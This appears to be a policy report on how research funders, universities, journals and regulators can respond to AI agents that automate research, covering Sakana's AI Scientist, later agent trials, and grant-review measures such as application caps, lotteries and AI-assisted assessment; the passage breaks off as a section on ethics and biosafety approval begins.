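# How research institutions, funders, laboratories and regulators can prepare for AI systems that automate scientific research

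## What AI research agents can do and which bodies oversee research

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of a research project, using tools such as code, databases or laboratory equipment. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers connect the model to software for searching the literature, running programs and reading the results, and often call the combined system an "AI scientist". Research is autonomous when the agent, rather than a person, chooses and carries out most of the steps between the question and the result.

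The idea of using AI to automate research is older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Adam, a robot that he and colleagues described in 2004 and 2009. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery and set the pattern for the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results determine the next experiment. In a cloud laboratory, by contrast, customers operate the equipment remotely by sending instructions over the internet, and the customer may be an AI agent.

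King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that connect a substantial part of the scientific loop, from hypothesis through experiment to revised belief. He warns that a language model does not qualify for the term just by writing a research paper. The system that made the term famous writes research papers and is the best-documented example of its kind.

### How Sakana's AI Scientist works

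The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the system. The system works only on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and involve no physical samples.

A user names a subfield, and a language model builds up an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. The software looks up each idea in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards those that too closely resemble published work.

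The system then runs experiments. In the simpler version, people supply working code for the system to modify. In the more open version, which the team used for its public test, the system writes its own code and explores a tree of attempts. Each attempt consists of a plan, a script, the results and some plots. If the script crashes, or a second model flags the plots as unclear, the system marks the attempt as faulty and may try to repair it. A model picks the most promising of the other attempts, and the system branches out from those. The search moves from a working prototype to tuning, then to the main experiments, and ends with ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see which ones matter. Each experiment can run for at most an hour, which limits the system to small-scale research.

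The system then fills in a blank conference template from its notes and searches the literature over 20 rounds for papers to cite. Finally, an "Automated Reviewer" generates five reviews of the paper and a final verdict. Lu and colleagues checked this reviewer against real conference decisions from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it was more lenient than the humans, passing 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with their 17%. This leniency matters because the team used the reviewer's scores to support its claim that the papers get better as the underlying models improve.

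### The workshop test

The team submitted three papers for human review to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was about deep-learning ideas that had failed to work, and it accepted papers more readily than the main conference. The conference leadership and the workshop organizers agreed beforehand. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

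One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The higher-scoring paper reported that a training penalty had failed to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The team withdrew it, as they had promised in advance, and the organizers said they would most likely have accepted it.

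*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the team's earlier technical report, describes many choices that people made along the way. The system produced about forty ideas in two batches, and between the batches the researchers changed the instructions to get more applied topics. They picked three ideas, ran the full system several times on each, read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. The team likens this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, which seems fair, but it means that people still judged what was worth submitting. The team also says it wanted to know whether the system could get one paper through peer review, not how often. According to *Nature*'s editorial on the work, reprinted in The Point's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026), peer review led the team to tone down its original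 claim to have automated the entire process, because humans had helped to filter the output.

The workshop also had a low bar, accepting 70% of submissions against 32% at the main conference. At that rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would be accepted. The AI Scientist had one of three accepted, even after selection. The team's own reviewers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. When they examined the code behind the accepted paper, they found that roughly 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. This overlap could seriously undermine the paper's results, and someone reading only the manuscript could hardly have spotted it. An independent evaluation of the system, cited in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), found that its literature review was weak and its experiments often failed.

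### What later agents have done

The workshop papers came from models available by early 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough later test. The team distrusted peer review as a measure because a developer can submit many papers at little expense and report only the acceptances. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same problems, then graded the agents' work.

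One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tables of new data differ from the data a model expects. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional money for processors and full access to the web. The agents did all of the engineering, including debugging crashed machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling the finished documents. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The agents' success with the engineering surprised the team. Of the eleven coauthors who had answered a question about it beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

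The research itself was poor. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both unambiguous rejections. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewing tools caught many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents only added caveats and kept the flawed design. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also ran over the page limit, which would have meant desk rejection, where staff or editors reject a paper before outside experts review it.

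The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. But a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software reproduced nearly every failure, so the failures are probably not specific to one model or set-up. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, and the result could easily change.

In a much larger experiment that ended in November 2026, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents on a shared platform for twelve weeks. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), led the study. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, produced 936 studies and started a journal. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reported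 that in a blind comparison the agents' studies were rated higher than recent human preprints on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance.

The first half of that result is weaker than it sounds. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, notes that the judges were two of Google's Gemini models and that the agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The second half rests on an uneven comparison. In continual learning, the agents' most popular topic, 20% of their studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or problem setting, against 90% of human papers, but those human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, and the agent studies had passed no comparable filter. The study has also not been peer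 reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened, as Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) pointed out.

Developers report better results, generally on tests that favor their systems more. Pfister (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, claims that the system's papers received higher average ratings than human papers from top conferences, but AI review agents gave the ratings. The company Intology says that its system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference in 2025, although humans helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, reports that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted a paper that people produced with a successor to The AI Scientist. Ha, one of the original system's creators, concedes that fully autonomous agents still suffer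 from "a limited ideation radius".

There is less evidence of what AI agents can do outside computing. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes agents that chose a research question and carried out a calibration study on real physics apparatus that people had assembled. In biomedicine, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) identifies several AI findings that laboratories have confirmed, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Biological tests are slow and expensive and often settle only part of the question, whereas a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost.

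### Three degrees of automation

Several authors have proposed scales of autonomy, but they classify the same system differently. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) places The AI Scientist at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, while King classes it as an "agentic system", a separate category from the integrated AI Scientist. For an institution that has to write rules, a coarser division is more useful, based on who chose the question and who examined the work before anyone relied on it.

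In the least autonomous case, AI assists a researcher, who supplies the hypothesis, hands over bounded stages such as a data analysis, and takes back control when each stage is done. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) calls such a system an automated research assistant. Existing rules are mostly adequate here because a named person can still understand and answer for each step. They mainly need to add disclosure. *Nature* already requires authors to disclose their use of language models and refuses to list a model as an author. It also encourages them to submit transcripts when a model contributed to the creative part of a study, according to the extract from its editorial in Information for Practice's *AI scientists are changing research* (2026).

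Some AI agents run a project under supervision. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) uses the term "research associate" for this arrangement: the researcher provides a question, a plan and a list of what has already failed, and the agent works through experiments for hours or days between reviews. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted by Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the working day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. Many of the best-known systems work this way, whatever their developers call them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists what people supplied to each. Kosmos, which runs twelve-hour investigations, received curated data and an objective. A system that spent six days on a computational physics manuscript received a field, curated knowledge and points at which its work had to pass review.

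In this situation, a journal or funder needs to know how good the supervision was, including how many runs the researcher discarded and whether anyone read the code. The forty ideas and repeated runs behind the workshop paper would not appear in a finished manuscript. A provenance record, a structured log of which data, code, models and people produced each part of a result, would preserve them.

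AI directs a programme when it also decides which questions to pursue and builds each project on the last. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model, includes an assessment of AI autonomy in research and development. Its top level begins at this point, where a system identifies research objectives as well as carrying them out. *Autonomous Research Agents* treats its top level as aspirational and assigns no system to it. The alphaXiv agents came fairly close to directing a programme, within themes that people had set. Without human direction, their work clustered around small models and minor variants of existing tests.

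Approving projects one at a time makes little sense here because nobody can list them in advance, so people have to set standing limits instead. King makes people responsible for the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review. The quantum-spin laboratory did this on a small scale. People configured a safety agent with fixed operating limits, and no experiment could start without the agent's approval.

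AI autonomy can vary within a single project. In *ZGCM-1*, contributors rated it at level 4 out of 5 for operational work such as running experiments, but at level 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. A form for reporting AI autonomy will therefore collect poor answers unless it has a separate question for each step. Autonomy also doesn't indicate quality. King points out that a system at the top of his scale could still produce trivial or incorrect work.

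### The bodies that oversee research

*Nature*'s editorial said in its title that "institutions, funders and publishers must respond". It described the output of AI research assistants as limited and rarely innovative so far, but warned that they produce papers so quickly and cheaply that the effort behind a piece of work is no longer a rough guide to its value. Sakana AI has also asked the scientific community for clear norms on AI-generated research. The bodies that would have to write those norms have very different powers, and each relies on some assumption about human researchers.

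| Body | What it decides | Its power | Assumption that agents break |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Funder**: an agency or charity that pays for research | Which proposals receive money | Contract: sets grant conditions and can stop payment | A proposal takes weeks of skilled work, so applications stay few enough to read |
| **University**: employs and trains researchers | Whom to appoint and promote; what counts as misconduct | Employment contracts and internal rules | The person named on the work did it and learned from it |
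| **Ethics committee**: approves research on human participants (in the United States, an institutional review board) | Whether a study may begin, and on what terms | Law or funding conditions, depending on the country; can suspend a study | An investigator fixes the plan in advance and seldom changes it |
| **Biosafety committee**: approves work with hazardous or genetically modified biological material | Which experiments may proceed, and with what containment | Law or funding conditions, depending on the country | A trained person designs the experiment and would notice danger |
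| **Preprint server**: a public archive, such as arXiv, that posts papers before peer review | Which papers to post after light screening | Terms of use: can decline or remove a paper | Papers take long enough to write that light screening suffices |
| **Journal**: publishes papers after outside experts review them | What to publish, correct or retract | Editorial policy and agreements with authors | The authors understand every result and can answer for it |
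| **Patent office**: grants temporary exclusive rights to inventions | Whether an invention qualifies, and who may own the right | Statute | A human being conceived the invention |
| **Medicines regulator**: judges the safety and benefit of drugs | Whether a drug may enter trials and go on sale | Statute: can refuse approval and halt trials | The applicant's staff can explain how the evidence arose |
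| **AI company**: builds the models on which agents run | Who may use a model, and for what | Terms of service, technical blocks and its own safety policies | Users and staff work at a pace that other people can follow |
| **Government**: makes law and funds public research | What the law requires, permits and pays for | Legislation, enforcement and public money | Research capacity grows slowly, with the number of trained scientists |

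The source of a body's authority affects how quickly it can act. A journal or a preprint server can rewrite its policy in weeks, and a funder can change its terms at the next call for proposals. A patent office that wanted to recognise a machine as an inventor would usually have to wait for a legislature or a court.

Coverage also has gaps, because each body reviews only projects that fall within its remit. The AI Scientist's workshop test went to the University of British Columbia's ethics committee, presumably because the experiment involved human reviewers; a machine doing research would not by itself have required ethics review. Biosafety committees mostly review work with physical material, so a project that runs entirely on computers may never reach one, even if it is dual-use research, meaning research whose results could serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The widest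 gap concerns internal deployment, a company's use of its own AI model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model. An AI company that uses agents to develop its next model can complete the research without applying to a funder or submitting anything to a journal.

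## Deciding which research to fund when proposals are cheap to write

Many research projects first receive outside scrutiny when researchers apply for funding. In a typical grant competition, a funder publishes a call with selection criteria, and researchers submit proposals describing their question, method, budget and qualifications. Staff remove ineligible proposals. Outside experts score the rest against the criteria and write comments, to which applicants can often reply. The Australian Research Council (ARC) aims for at least two experts per application in most of its schemes, according to the ARC's *The Peer Review Process*. A panel then ranks the proposals, and the funder funds them in order until the money runs out.

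A proposal takes weeks to write, which limits how many the panel receives. It also helps the panel tell applicants apart, because a researcher who has thought an experiment through can write a convincing plan more easily than one who hasn't. Economists would call the proposal a signal, and a signal works only while weak candidates need more effort to produce it than strong ones do.

AI agents remove most of the work of writing a proposal for everybody. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, told a webinar that a chatbot may help to polish a proposal, but an agent "will go off and write the application and submit it for you" (Times Higher Education, *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, 2026). The agent can work from the researcher's papers, the funder's criteria and past winning proposals, and can review and improve its own drafts. Rees expects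 this to cause "quality compression", in which the worst proposals get better while the best stay the same.

When AI makes proposals look more similar in merit, rankings become less reliable even if reviewers work as well as before. Suppose differences in merit account for half of the variance in scores, and disagreement among reviewers for the other half. If AI halves the spread of apparent merit, the variance due to merit falls to a quarter of its old value, and merit then explains only a fifth of the variance in scores. To get back to half, the funder would need four times as many reviewers per proposal, and it would also have more proposals to review.

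In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, an Australian researcher describes using PRISM, a free writing tool from OpenAI, to write a new version of a grant application that had failed. He gave it a funding scheme's criteria, a guide to good applications, and the failed application's title and aim. After about twenty more prompts, he had a draft that he found clearer than his original and thought could win funding with some polishing. The draft took him very little effort, but no panel scored it, so his view of its chances is a guess. Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System* reports that four in five applicants to Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, prepare their bids with generative AI.

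### How far application numbers have risen

Rees and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected figures from 12 funders for a comment article in *Nature* in April 2026. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications grew by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies a rise of about a third from 2024 to 2025. Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

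ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the timing fits, but that is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly whether or how" AI use affected the volume and quality of applications. Wilsdon went a little further in RoRI's announcement, saying AI likely explains a significant portion of the increase. But applicants to all these schemes could use much the same chatbots, so much of the tenfold difference in growth is probably due to other factors, such as job prospects, budgets and eligibility rules.

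The evidence on the quality of applications is mixed. Rees and Wilsdon found that only 5% of applications fell below the threshold for further consideration in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. This is consistent with compression, although the comparison starts four years before ChatGPT. In ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu and a former evaluator for the European Research Council (ERC), says that she had far more applications to review and that their average quality had not improved. She put the AI-generated share at 60% because the material was dull, poor and unoriginal. Someone who recognises AI text by its dullness will miss the good AI text, so her impression and the funders' figures could both be right.

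### A worked example: the ERC's Starting Grants

The European Research Council (ERC)'s Starting Grants generally give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. The call that closed in October 2026 drew 7,710 applications, up 60% in a year, while the planned budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, enough for about 373 grants. The expected success rate is therefore 4.8%. It was 8.8% in the previous round and 12.2% in the round before that, according to EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*. Most of the latest fall comes from the extra applications, since funding the previous round's 421 grants would raise the rate to only 5.5%.

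An ERC proposal has a five-page part on the idea and a seven-page part on methods, according to ICTP's *ERC publishes Work Programme 2027*. To estimate the burden on reviewers, we can assume that three reviewers spend two hours each on every first-stage application, and that 1,000 applications reach the second stage, where five reviewers spend four hours each on every application.

| | 2026 round | 2027 round |
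|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,807 | 7,710 |
| Grants | 421 | about 373 (planned) |
| Success rate | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| First-stage reviewing (assumed) | 28,800 hours | 46,300 hours |
| Second-stage reviewing (assumed) | 20,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Reviewing per grant | 116 hours | 178 hours |

The total for the new round is about 66,000 hours, or some 40 people working full-time for a year. Halving the time for each first-stage review would cut that to 43,000 hours. But first-stage work would still grow in proportion to the number of applications, and the reviewers come from the same limited pool of specialists.

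The ERC widened its eligibility rules at the same time, so the whole increase can't be attributed to AI. Researchers could previously apply between two and seven years after their doctorate; now they can apply from graduation until ten years afterwards. This doubles the window from five years to ten, so if each year's graduates had applied at the old rate, applications would have doubled without AI. The newly eligible probably apply less often, since recent graduates have short research records and more senior people can apply for other grants, but the wider window could in principle explain the entire rise.

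The trend before the change gives another estimate. The ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025) reports that applications grew by 13% in one round and 22.4% in the next under the old window. Growth at those rates would account for between 620 and 1,080 of the 2,903 additional applications. The wider window, plus any acceleration from better AI, would account for the remaining 63% to 78% of the increase.

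Even the earlier trend had other possible causes, including the extra money that the ERC offers to researchers who move to Europe. Consolidator Grants, the ERC's scheme for the next career stage, are a useful comparison because their January 2026 deadline came before a similar change to their eligibility window. Applications for them fell by 2% that year after rising by about a third the year before, based on figures from the Horizon Europe Office in Ukraine's *EUR 673 million is allocated to finance ERC Consolidator Grants 2026*. AI tools improved over the whole period. The ERC could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing application numbers by years since doctorate, because the wider window cannot explain growth among people two to seven years past their doctorate.

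### Whether AI makes proposals safer

The number of proposals is the more visible problem, but AI may also change what researchers propose. The best evidence comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Northwestern University. The team obtained a rare complete record of the proposals, both funded and rejected, that two large American universities sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 2021 to 2025. The record covers about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals, and the team added the public abstracts of 131,000 funded awards.

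The team estimated how much of an abstract a language model had written by comparing its words with those in two sets of abstracts. The first set was from 2021, before language models were in wide use, and the second was the same set rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The method treats a text as a mixture, (1 − α) × human writing + α × machine writing, and finds the α that fits best. Estimated use rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with α near zero and the other with α around 10–15%.

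The team then measured how distinctive each proposal was. They used software to turn each abstract into a vector representing its content and computed its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They also compared proposals by the same investigator with one another, so the results do not merely reflect differences between people who like AI and people who don't.

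At both the NSF and the NIH, proposals and awards with more AI involvement were less distinct from recently funded work. Among awards, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. At the NIH, the same increase was associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher and about 5% more publications, but no significant increase in highly cited papers. At the NSF, the team found no association between AI use and either success or publications.

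The convergence seems to lie in the ideas rather than the wording, because distinctiveness scores barely moved when Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts. Whether AI causes the convergence is less clear. Researchers may well use chatbots for routine proposals and write the daring ones themselves, which would produce the same correlation. The data also come from only two universities and cover people drafting with chatbots, not AI agents choosing the research question.

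A shift of five percentile points would hardly matter in one proposal, but it matters to a funder because the shifts all go in the same direction. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), Qian says that AI helps individual researchers while their ideas collectively converge. Hao and colleagues concluded something similar about research itself, that AI tools expand scientists' impact but narrow science's focus, in a 2026 *Nature* paper cited in The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system*. The narrow range of topics that the alphaXiv agents chose is a more extreme case.

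### UKRI's eight measures

UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder in Britain, has adopted the broadest response so far. From October 2026, UKRI is bringing together eight measures:

- demand management, meaning limits on how many applications a call receives, worked out with universities for calls that are likely to be oversubscribed;
- larger and longer awards for research on government priorities, so that researchers apply less often;
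- freedom for the staff who run each call to choose how to assess it;
- in-person checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards;
- more distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals;
- a test of initial sorting by staff, including desk rejection;
- a trial of weighted scoring that balances excellence against a call's strategic aims;
- a trial of AI-assisted assessment, beginning with past applications.

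The package also serves UKRI's goal of faster funding decisions, which has little to do with AI. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reported that UKRI wants to halve its processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for applicant-led bids. Several of the eight measures are still experiments, and UKRI's *Improving the funding service* says that no single one will suit every call. The case for each measure depends on which of the proposal's two functions it can take over, limiting the number of applications or telling applicants apart.

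### Caps and bans

Notice NOT-OD-25-132 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced two rules for applications from 25 September 2025. Under the text published in the Federal Register (NIH, 2025), a principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, may submit at most six applications a year. The NIH also will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" it or any section of it. If the NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct inquiry, disallow costs or end the grant. In the notice, the NIH cites evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

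The cap will stop such people, but the NIH says that few investigators average more than six applications a year. If the typical researcher goes from one application to two, the total roughly doubles while most people stay well below the limit. A large laboratory can also spread its applications among its senior members, because an application counts towards a person's six only if it names them as a principal investigator, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025). Still, a cap costs almost nothing to run and requires no judgement about who wrote what, and it will matter more as agents make 40 applications as easy to produce as four.

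The ban on AI-written text is harder to defend. Rees says attempts to detect AI "produce a huge number of false positives". The notice also doesn't define "substantially developed", and the 10–15% of AI-written text that Qian and colleagues found in a typical AI-assisted abstract probably wouldn't qualify. Their results suggest that AI use was associated with success at the agency that later restricted it, though most of their data predate the rule.

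The ban could deter people even without catching most offenders. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, says that the university's investigators must certify that AI did not substantially develop their application. A false certification is a serious risk to a career. But this deterrence works best on honest applicants and leaves the advantage with those willing to lie.

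Other funders hold applicants responsible for the content, however they produced it. According to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*, the ARC lets applicants use AI to test ideas, improve language and summarise text, and regards them as authors of whatever they submit. Sanctions can be as severe as the NIH's. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* reserves the right to bar a person indefinitely from applying if AI use leads to misconduct. Moora, who has found invented references in applications, suggests checking that the cited sources exist before reviewers start reading. A careful AI agent would pass this check, but the check takes little effort and penalises an actual fault.

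### Institutional quotas

A funder can also cap the number of proposals each university submits. If 100 universities may each send three, the funder receives at most 300, however good the agents become. Each university then has to hold its own competition to choose its three.

Rees complains that such short-term fixes shift work onto universities. Universities' internal committees will be reading the same AI-polished text, and they make their choices out of public view. The hidden selection was a problem for UKRI's (2025) analysis of a scheme at the Natural Environment Research Council, one of its constituent councils. Because universities had already sifted the applications, the applicants might not have reflected the diversity of the people eligible to apply.

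One advantage of quotas is that an applicant's colleagues make the first selection, and they know things that a distant panel does not. They can ask the applicant to explain the idea, and they may know whether the laboratory can do the work. Relying on colleagues' knowledge helps established staff more than newcomers, so a funder that sets quotas should at least ask universities who applied internally and whom they turned down.

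Limits on resubmission have a similar effect on the number of proposals, but researchers dislike them. In spring 2026 the ERC planned to make low-scoring applicants wait longer before reapplying, but it dropped the plan for its main grants after protests. Another common remedy is a short first-round application. The ARC has just removed this step from its Discovery Projects scheme after reviewing the two-step process, according to its *Release of the National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report*.

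### Getting applicants and staff to share the reviewing

In distributed peer review, applicants review each other's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Ethical Marketing News' *International fellowships to explore AI’s impact on science* reports that in a pilot for a fellowship programme on AI's effects on science, every applicant reviewed eight to ten rival proposals. If everyone reviews eight, each proposal receives about eight reviews, whether 100 people apply or 10,000.

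This rule also makes applying take work again, since someone who submitted 40 proposals would have to write 320 reviews. That holds only if people write the reviews themselves, and Wilsdon expects reviewers to use the same agents as applicants. An older objection is that applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, but a funder can address this by splitting applicants into groups so that nobody scores a proposal competing with their own for the same money. UKRI calls its trials promising and is now working on the method with funders in the United States, Germany and Canada, but its announcement gives no results.

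Desk rejection by staff saves reviewers' time when many proposals are plainly bad. It looks less useful when applicants write with AI, because polished proposals are seldom plainly bad. If only about 5% of applications now fall below the quality threshold, as in Rees and Wilsdon's figures, staff can reject few applications without making the fine judgements that experts find hard.

### Interviews and track records

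Interviews test whether applicants understand their proposals, and an AI agent can't supply that understanding. Meeting in person also makes it harder for applicants to get help from an AI during the conversation. But interviews take a lot of expert time, so funders can interview only a shortlist. Kristiina Tõnnisson, who heads the Estonian Research Council, says funders are already discussing whether final-round interviews contribute enough to justify that time. In the ERC example, a panel would still have to reduce 7,710 written applications to about 1,000 before interviewing anyone. Interviews would not help good applicants rejected at that first stage.

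Rees and Wilsdon would also change the first stage, so that funders put less weight on the proposal and more on the investigator, the team and their past and current research. AI would assemble a profile of each applicant's publications, collaborations, range of methods and career path, then shortlist people whose record fits what they say in the application.

Funding researchers on their record risks giving more money to those who already have it. Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge this, and call for transparency to protect early-career researchers and less prestigious institutions. Rees also says records should be judged by career stage, but that only partly helps with a scheme like the Starting Grants, which now accepts people who have just finished a doctorate. Publication records are also getting easier to inflate as AI agents learn to write papers, which is also a problem for hiring and promotion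 committees.

Track records may add less to funding decisions than one might think. In the first round of the New Horizons scheme, run by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, reviewers ranked proposals without knowing who had written them. The panel then learned the names and assessed each team's ability to deliver, but no ranking changed, according to UKRI (2025), which covered 1,203 applications from that round. Awards also tended to differ less between demographic groups than in comparable schemes with named applicants. A funder that switched to judging people would lose any benefits that anonymity brought there.

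### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals in the middle, a funder can use a partial lottery. The panel picks out the applications good enough to fund, and a draw decides among those it cannot separate. The Natural Environment Research Council used this design in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme. The best proposals received money automatically, a lower band went into a draw, and the panel rejected the rest.

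UKRI analysed 606 applications and 112 awards to see whether the draw reduced bias. Differences in award rates by age, disability, ethnicity and sex were typically about half as large as under the earlier schemes. This is only limited evidence that the draw reduced bias, because the differences were small enough to be chance, the council had changed many other things at the same time, and some of the draws came out about as favourably as they could have. The draw also could not have removed the gaps entirely, because panels had already scored a disproportionate number of applicants from under-represented groups as uncompetitive.

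None of this is directly about AI, where the argument for lotteries is simpler. If compression has made the ranking close to arbitrary, funders can choose more quickly and honestly by drawing lots. But a lottery also favors people who submit more proposals. If 200 proposals go into a draw for 50 grants, a person with one proposal has a 25% chance of a grant, while a person with four different proposals has about a 68% chance of at least one. An AI agent can write the three extra proposals in an afternoon, so a lottery needs a strict limit on entries per person.

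### AI-assisted assessment

The remaining option is to let AI do some of the judging. Tõnnisson has described one version, in which AI would rank all applications and experts would skip the bottom third. Under the assumptions used for the ERC above, that would save about 15,000 hours, nearly a quarter of the total.

The Estonian Research Council is testing whether this could work. It has given language models projects that human experts have already evaluated, and is comparing the two sets of assessments. The investigators checked with their teams beforehand, and nobody objected. According to ERR News' *Prorector*, the council also considered building its own system, but found that solutions developed specifically for Estonia performed considerably worse than large language models. The council expects its first conclusions before Christmas 2026.

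The University of Tartu, through Moora, objected that the council's letter did not make clear what task the AI would perform, how the council would judge the results, or who would process the unpublished ideas in proposals. Moora argued that a rejected applicant might have no meaningful way to challenge an AI's assessment, because nobody can easily tell what it is based on. A human expert, by contrast, declares conflicts of interest and puts a reputation at stake. Moora also fears that researchers will start writing for the algorithm, and that AI will favour familiar ideas because it "can only evaluate what it knows".

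Tõnnisson replies that the models run in closed environments and that the trial exists to investigate exactly these risks. This is a fair answer to the worry about confidentiality, but it is less convincing on novelty, because the trial compares the models' judgments with those of past experts. Agreement shows that a model can reproduce the experts' preferences, including any preference for safe ideas. A model that rejected every unusual proposal could still agree with the panels most of the time if the panels had rejected most of those proposals too.

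UKRI's trial will have the same limitation, since it too will compare what AI would have concluded with what people decided. Lu and colleagues tested their automated paper reviewer in a similar way. Funders could learn more by also checking how the models score funded projects that later proved important, although rejected projects mostly leave no such record. They could also submit several versions of the same idea, including some that an agent has rewritten to raise the score, and see how much the score changes. If it changes a lot, the funder would be rewarding applicants for having a better agent.

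### Paying for variety

Most of these measures deal with the volume of proposals, and some could make ideas converge further. Judging applicants by track record favours established lines of work, and AI assessors may favour proposals that resemble past winners. Rees warns that if agents write the proposals and other agents trained on the same material review them, the system will end up measuring how well agents simulate what funders used to reward.

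Qian and colleagues suggest mechanisms that protect riskier exploration and keep the portfolio diverse. Australia plans something similar with Explore, a scheme for high-risk research that should open in March 2027. The ARC's *Explore* lists indicative grants of A$50,000 to A$400,000 over up to three years, and includes trials of innovative methods among the work they may support. With a separate budget, unusual proposals compete only with each other, not with polished, safe ones. Funders can also vary how they choose proposals. An independent review for UKRI in 2023 urged them to do so widely and to design the process afresh for each scheme, so that no single style of proposal wins everywhere.

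A funder could also use the Northwestern team's distance measure to track each year whether its awards are becoming more similar. It would have to avoid scoring individual proposals with the measure, because if distinctiveness earned points, an agent could easily produce proposals that were very different from everything funded before but had no other merit.

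## Approving and supervising experiments run by AI agents

Even after winning a grant, researchers may need approval from an ethics or biosafety committee before they start. The committee reviews a written protocol. For a study of people, the protocol describes whom the researchers will recruit, what participants will do, what the researchers will tell them and how they will store the data. For biological work, it lists the materials, procedures and containment. It also names a responsible investigator, who is accountable for the work and reports accidents and unexpected harm.

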